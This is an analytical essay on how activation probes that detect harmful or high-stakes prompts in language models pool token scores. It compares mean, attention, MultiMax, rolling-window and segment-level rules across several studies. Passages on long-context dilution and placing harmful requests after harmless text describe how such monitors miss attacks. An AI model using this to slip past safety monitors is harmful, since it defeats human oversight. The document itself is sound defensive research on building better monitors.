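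Attention pooling missed 10% of the short attacks and 88% of the long ones. The likely cause is that softmax gives each token less weight as the text grows, as also happens in attention heads. For one token to keep half the weight among n tokens, its attention score must be log(n − 1) higher than the others', which is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 13.7 for 900,000. Training only on short prompts doesn't require a probe to learn a gap that large.

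Kramár and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with the single highest-scoring token. Their attention probe has several heads, each with its own weights a and values v, and they call the new version MultiMax:

attention score = sum over heads h of (aₕ₁vₕ₁ + … + aₕₙvₕₙ)

MultiMax score = sum over heads h of max(vₕ₁, …, vₕₙ)

They also tried a rolling window of ten tokens, with attention weights inside each window and a maximum across windows.

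| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Trained with attention, used with MultiMax | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Trained and used with MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

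In the paper's results, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts and missed most of the attacks. This contradicts the paper's claim at one point that attention pooling "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts".

Taking the maximum nearly eliminated the missed attacks but caused many false alarms. Some increase is unavoidable, because a longer text has more harmless tokens that could score above the threshold by accident. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the false-alarm rate is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000. Real tokens aren't independent, but longer texts still cause more false alarms. Averaging over a window reduces this effect, since several neighbouring tokens must score high by accident.

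Length wasn't the only cause of the false alarms. The probe trained with attention but used with MultiMax also flagged 70% of harmless conversations about computer security, compared with 3% for the same kind of probe used with attention. The rate was also 3% for a probe trained with MultiMax from the start. Training with attention apparently lets a probe give a harmless token a high value as long as the token gets little weight. MultiMax takes the highest value regardless of weight, so it can pick out such a token.

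The choice of threshold also affects these figures. Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold on short prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the published rates for long prompts, is about 4.1 for both the rolling window and the probe trained with MultiMax. The two probes therefore separate long attacks from long harmless prompts about equally well, and most of the difference in their rates comes from where the threshold falls. For mean pooling, d′ is only 0.2, so moving the threshold would probably not have helped much.

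Attention pooling can work on long prompts if the training data include them. A probe trained this way missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much. The original attention probe's failure therefore reflects its training as much as its pooling rule. Chat models similarly refuse more reliably in long contexts after training on long examples.

A detector can also avoid some of the trade-off by passing unclear cases to a language model. Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide alone when its score was below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and sent the prompts in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error overlapped.

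### Recalibrating an average

Dilution affects a mean less when harmful and harmless texts stay far apart. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested this with Falcon-Mamba-7B, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. They added harmless sentences to harmful prompts and pooled the token scores using both a mean and a softmax-weighted sum, which gives more weight to tokens with high harm scores.

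The mean-pooled score of harmful prompts fell from 7.86 to −3.8 as Bosco and Srinivasan added sentences, and the detector missed most of the prompts. The diluted prompts still scored far above harmless ones, which averaged −23.69. When the researchers lowered the threshold to about −18, which gave false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, the mean-pooled detector again flagged every harmful prompt, even with 256 added sentences. The harm-weighted score stayed at 57 throughout, well above its threshold of 6.

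The mean-pooled detector's recovery is less impressive than it looks. As sentences are added, the mean approaches their average score, which Bosco and Srinivasan note is itself above the new threshold of −18. Adding enough of the same sentences to a harmless prompt should therefore set off the detector too. The 1% false-alarm rate seems to have been measured on harmless prompts without added text, since their average stayed at −23.69. A fairer test would add the same sentences to both harmful and harmless prompts.

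The harm-weighted score avoids this problem as long as the added sentences contain no high-scoring tokens. When one token scores far above the rest, the score behaves almost like a maximum, so it should be prone to the same false alarms in very long texts. The Gemini prompts were much longer than 256 sentences, which may be why MultiMax had trouble there and the harm-weighted score had none here.

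### Conversations in which every part matters

Mean pooling did much better in the comparison by McKenzie and colleagues. They looked for high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical or financial advice, where a model's answer could have serious consequences. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with examples written by GPT-4o, then tested them on six other datasets.

Attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best, with only small differences between them. Last-token pooling was consistently poor. Maximum and rolling-window pooling came close to the best rules only on one small set of medical dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes usually depend on the whole conversation, whereas in the medical dialogues a few specific words may reveal them.

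The conversations in these collections are also short, averaging about 300 tokens, so little harmless text dilutes the signal. A cyberattack request in a 900,000-token prompt is nearly the opposite, with all the evidence in one small part. The ranking of the rules reverses because the evidence is distributed differently, and neither study shows that one rule is best in general.

Even the attention probe, which used the best pooling rule, raised false alarms and missed high-stakes conversations. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a detector. It flagged a harmless message about leaving through emergency exit doors, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". Placing a harmful request after a harmless one could lower the score. In one example, the probe gave an alarming word a high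 harm score but put most of its attention on harmless words nearby, so it rated the message as low-stakes.

### Why one high token is weak evidence

False alarms on single words are a particular problem in biology and chemistry, where harmless expert discussions use many of the same terms as harmful requests. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a detector in these fields should require consistent evidence over a stretch of text, not one or two high-scoring tokens.

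Their method changes how the probe learns. It averages token scores over windows of 16 tokens, takes the eight highest window averages, and uses the mean of those eight as the score for the whole exchange. A second part of the training penalises uneven scores in harmless exchanges:

penalty = weighted average of (window score − mean window score)²

This penalty gives more weight to windows that look more harmful. In use, the detector tracks a running average of the scores as the text arrives.

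The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The measure is roughly the average share of harmful exchanges caught at false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, with the rates on a logarithmic scale, which gives low rates more weight.

| Training method | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling window with attention | 56.5% | 70.1% |
| Softmax over windows | 65.4% | 78.9% |
| Eight highest windows | 78.8% | 81.0% |
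| Eight highest windows, with penalty | 82.2% | 81.7% |

The rolling window with attention, which Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini, did worst here. The penalty helped in biology, but its gain in chemistry was smaller than the variation between training runs. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges as well made the results slightly worse. He and colleagues explain that the evidence in a harmful exchange can appear in several separate places, so its scores should be uneven.

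Eight windows worked better than four, which supports the argument for more evidence, but sixteen worked worse, probably because too much harmless text again diluted the signs of harm.

However, a single token can raise the scores of all eight windows, because the windows start one token apart and a token in the middle of a text belongs to sixteen of them. If that token scores 32 and all others score 0, each of the sixteen windows averages 2, and so do the eight highest. Two neighbouring tokens that score 16 each give the same result. Averaging within windows makes an isolated token count for less than it would under a maximum, but it doesn't require a second token to score highly. The penalty on uneven scores comes closer to doing that, because it trains the probe not to give one word in a harmless text a very high score.

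The running average gives further support for sustained evidence. He and colleagues compute it as

new average = γ · (current score) + (1 − γ) · (previous average)

Of the four values of γ tested, from 0.1 to 0.7, the smallest worked best in both fields. A smaller γ gives the detector a longer memory and makes it respond less to any one score.

Keywords still caused errors. The researchers wrote 448 plainly harmless prompts that mention dangerous organisms or toxins, for example in crossword clues and requests to correct a typo. Every probe and a language model trained as a detector did worse on these than on the other biology tests. Long technical discussions also remained difficult, because many harmless sentences full of technical terms can look like consistent evidence of harm. No way of pooling can fix this if the token scores don't distinguish a harmful purpose from a harmless one.

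He and colleagues also tested their method on the six collections of high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues. For Llama-3.1-8B, it performed best on only one collection. Mean, softmax or attention pooling performed best on the other five.

### Reading harm and deciding to refuse

These results show which pooling rules work well for probes on a model's activations, but not which rule the model uses when it refuses. The probes were trained on labels for harmful or high-stakes text, not on the model's own refusals. A model could average its cues and miss harm that a detector using the maximum token score would catch.

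Last-token pooling was the weakest rule in the comparison by McKenzie and colleagues, yet a chat model computes the first token of its answer from the last position of the prompt. The model's late layers can use the information that attention brings to that position in ways that a linear probe on one middle layer cannot.

Bosco and Srinivasan found a clearer separation between detecting harm and deciding whether to refuse. In Falcon-Mamba, one internal quantity controls how strongly each token updates the running state. A probe on this quantity ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 95% of the time, even when the two kinds of prompt had similar wording. But holding the quantity constant didn't change the model's refusals.

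*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared last-token, mean and attention pooling on Llama-3.1-8B for deception, high-stakes awareness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best pooling rule depended on the behaviour and the data. The best direction for detecting a behaviour can also differ from the best one for causing it. For deception and high-stakes awareness, directions from logistic regression detected best and differences between class averages steered best, while the reverse was true for sycophancy. The layer that steered best could also come well before the layer that detected best.

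Researchers could learn more about refusal from pooling rules if they trained the rules to predict whether the model refuses instead of whether the text is harmful. The most useful prompts would be harmful ones that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, because a harm detector and a refusal predictor should disagree on them. Researchers would then need to change the token activations that the best rule relies on and check whether refusal changes as the rule predicts.
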